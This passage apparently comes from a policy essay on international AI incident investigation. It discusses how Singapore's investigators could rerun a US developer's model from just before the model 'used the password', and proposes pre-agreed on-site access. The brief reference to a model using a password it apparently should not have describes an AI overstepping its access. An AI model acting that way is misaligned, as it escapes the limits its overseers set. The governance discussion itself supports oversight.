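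Singapore's investigators would still need to rerun the exact model from just before it used the password. The developer would probably object to sending its weights abroad, and the US government might forbid it. The two countries could agree to let the investigators run the model on the developer's premises with an American official present. They would have to agree to this before an incident, because the developer might no longer have the version that failed if they negotiated afterwards.
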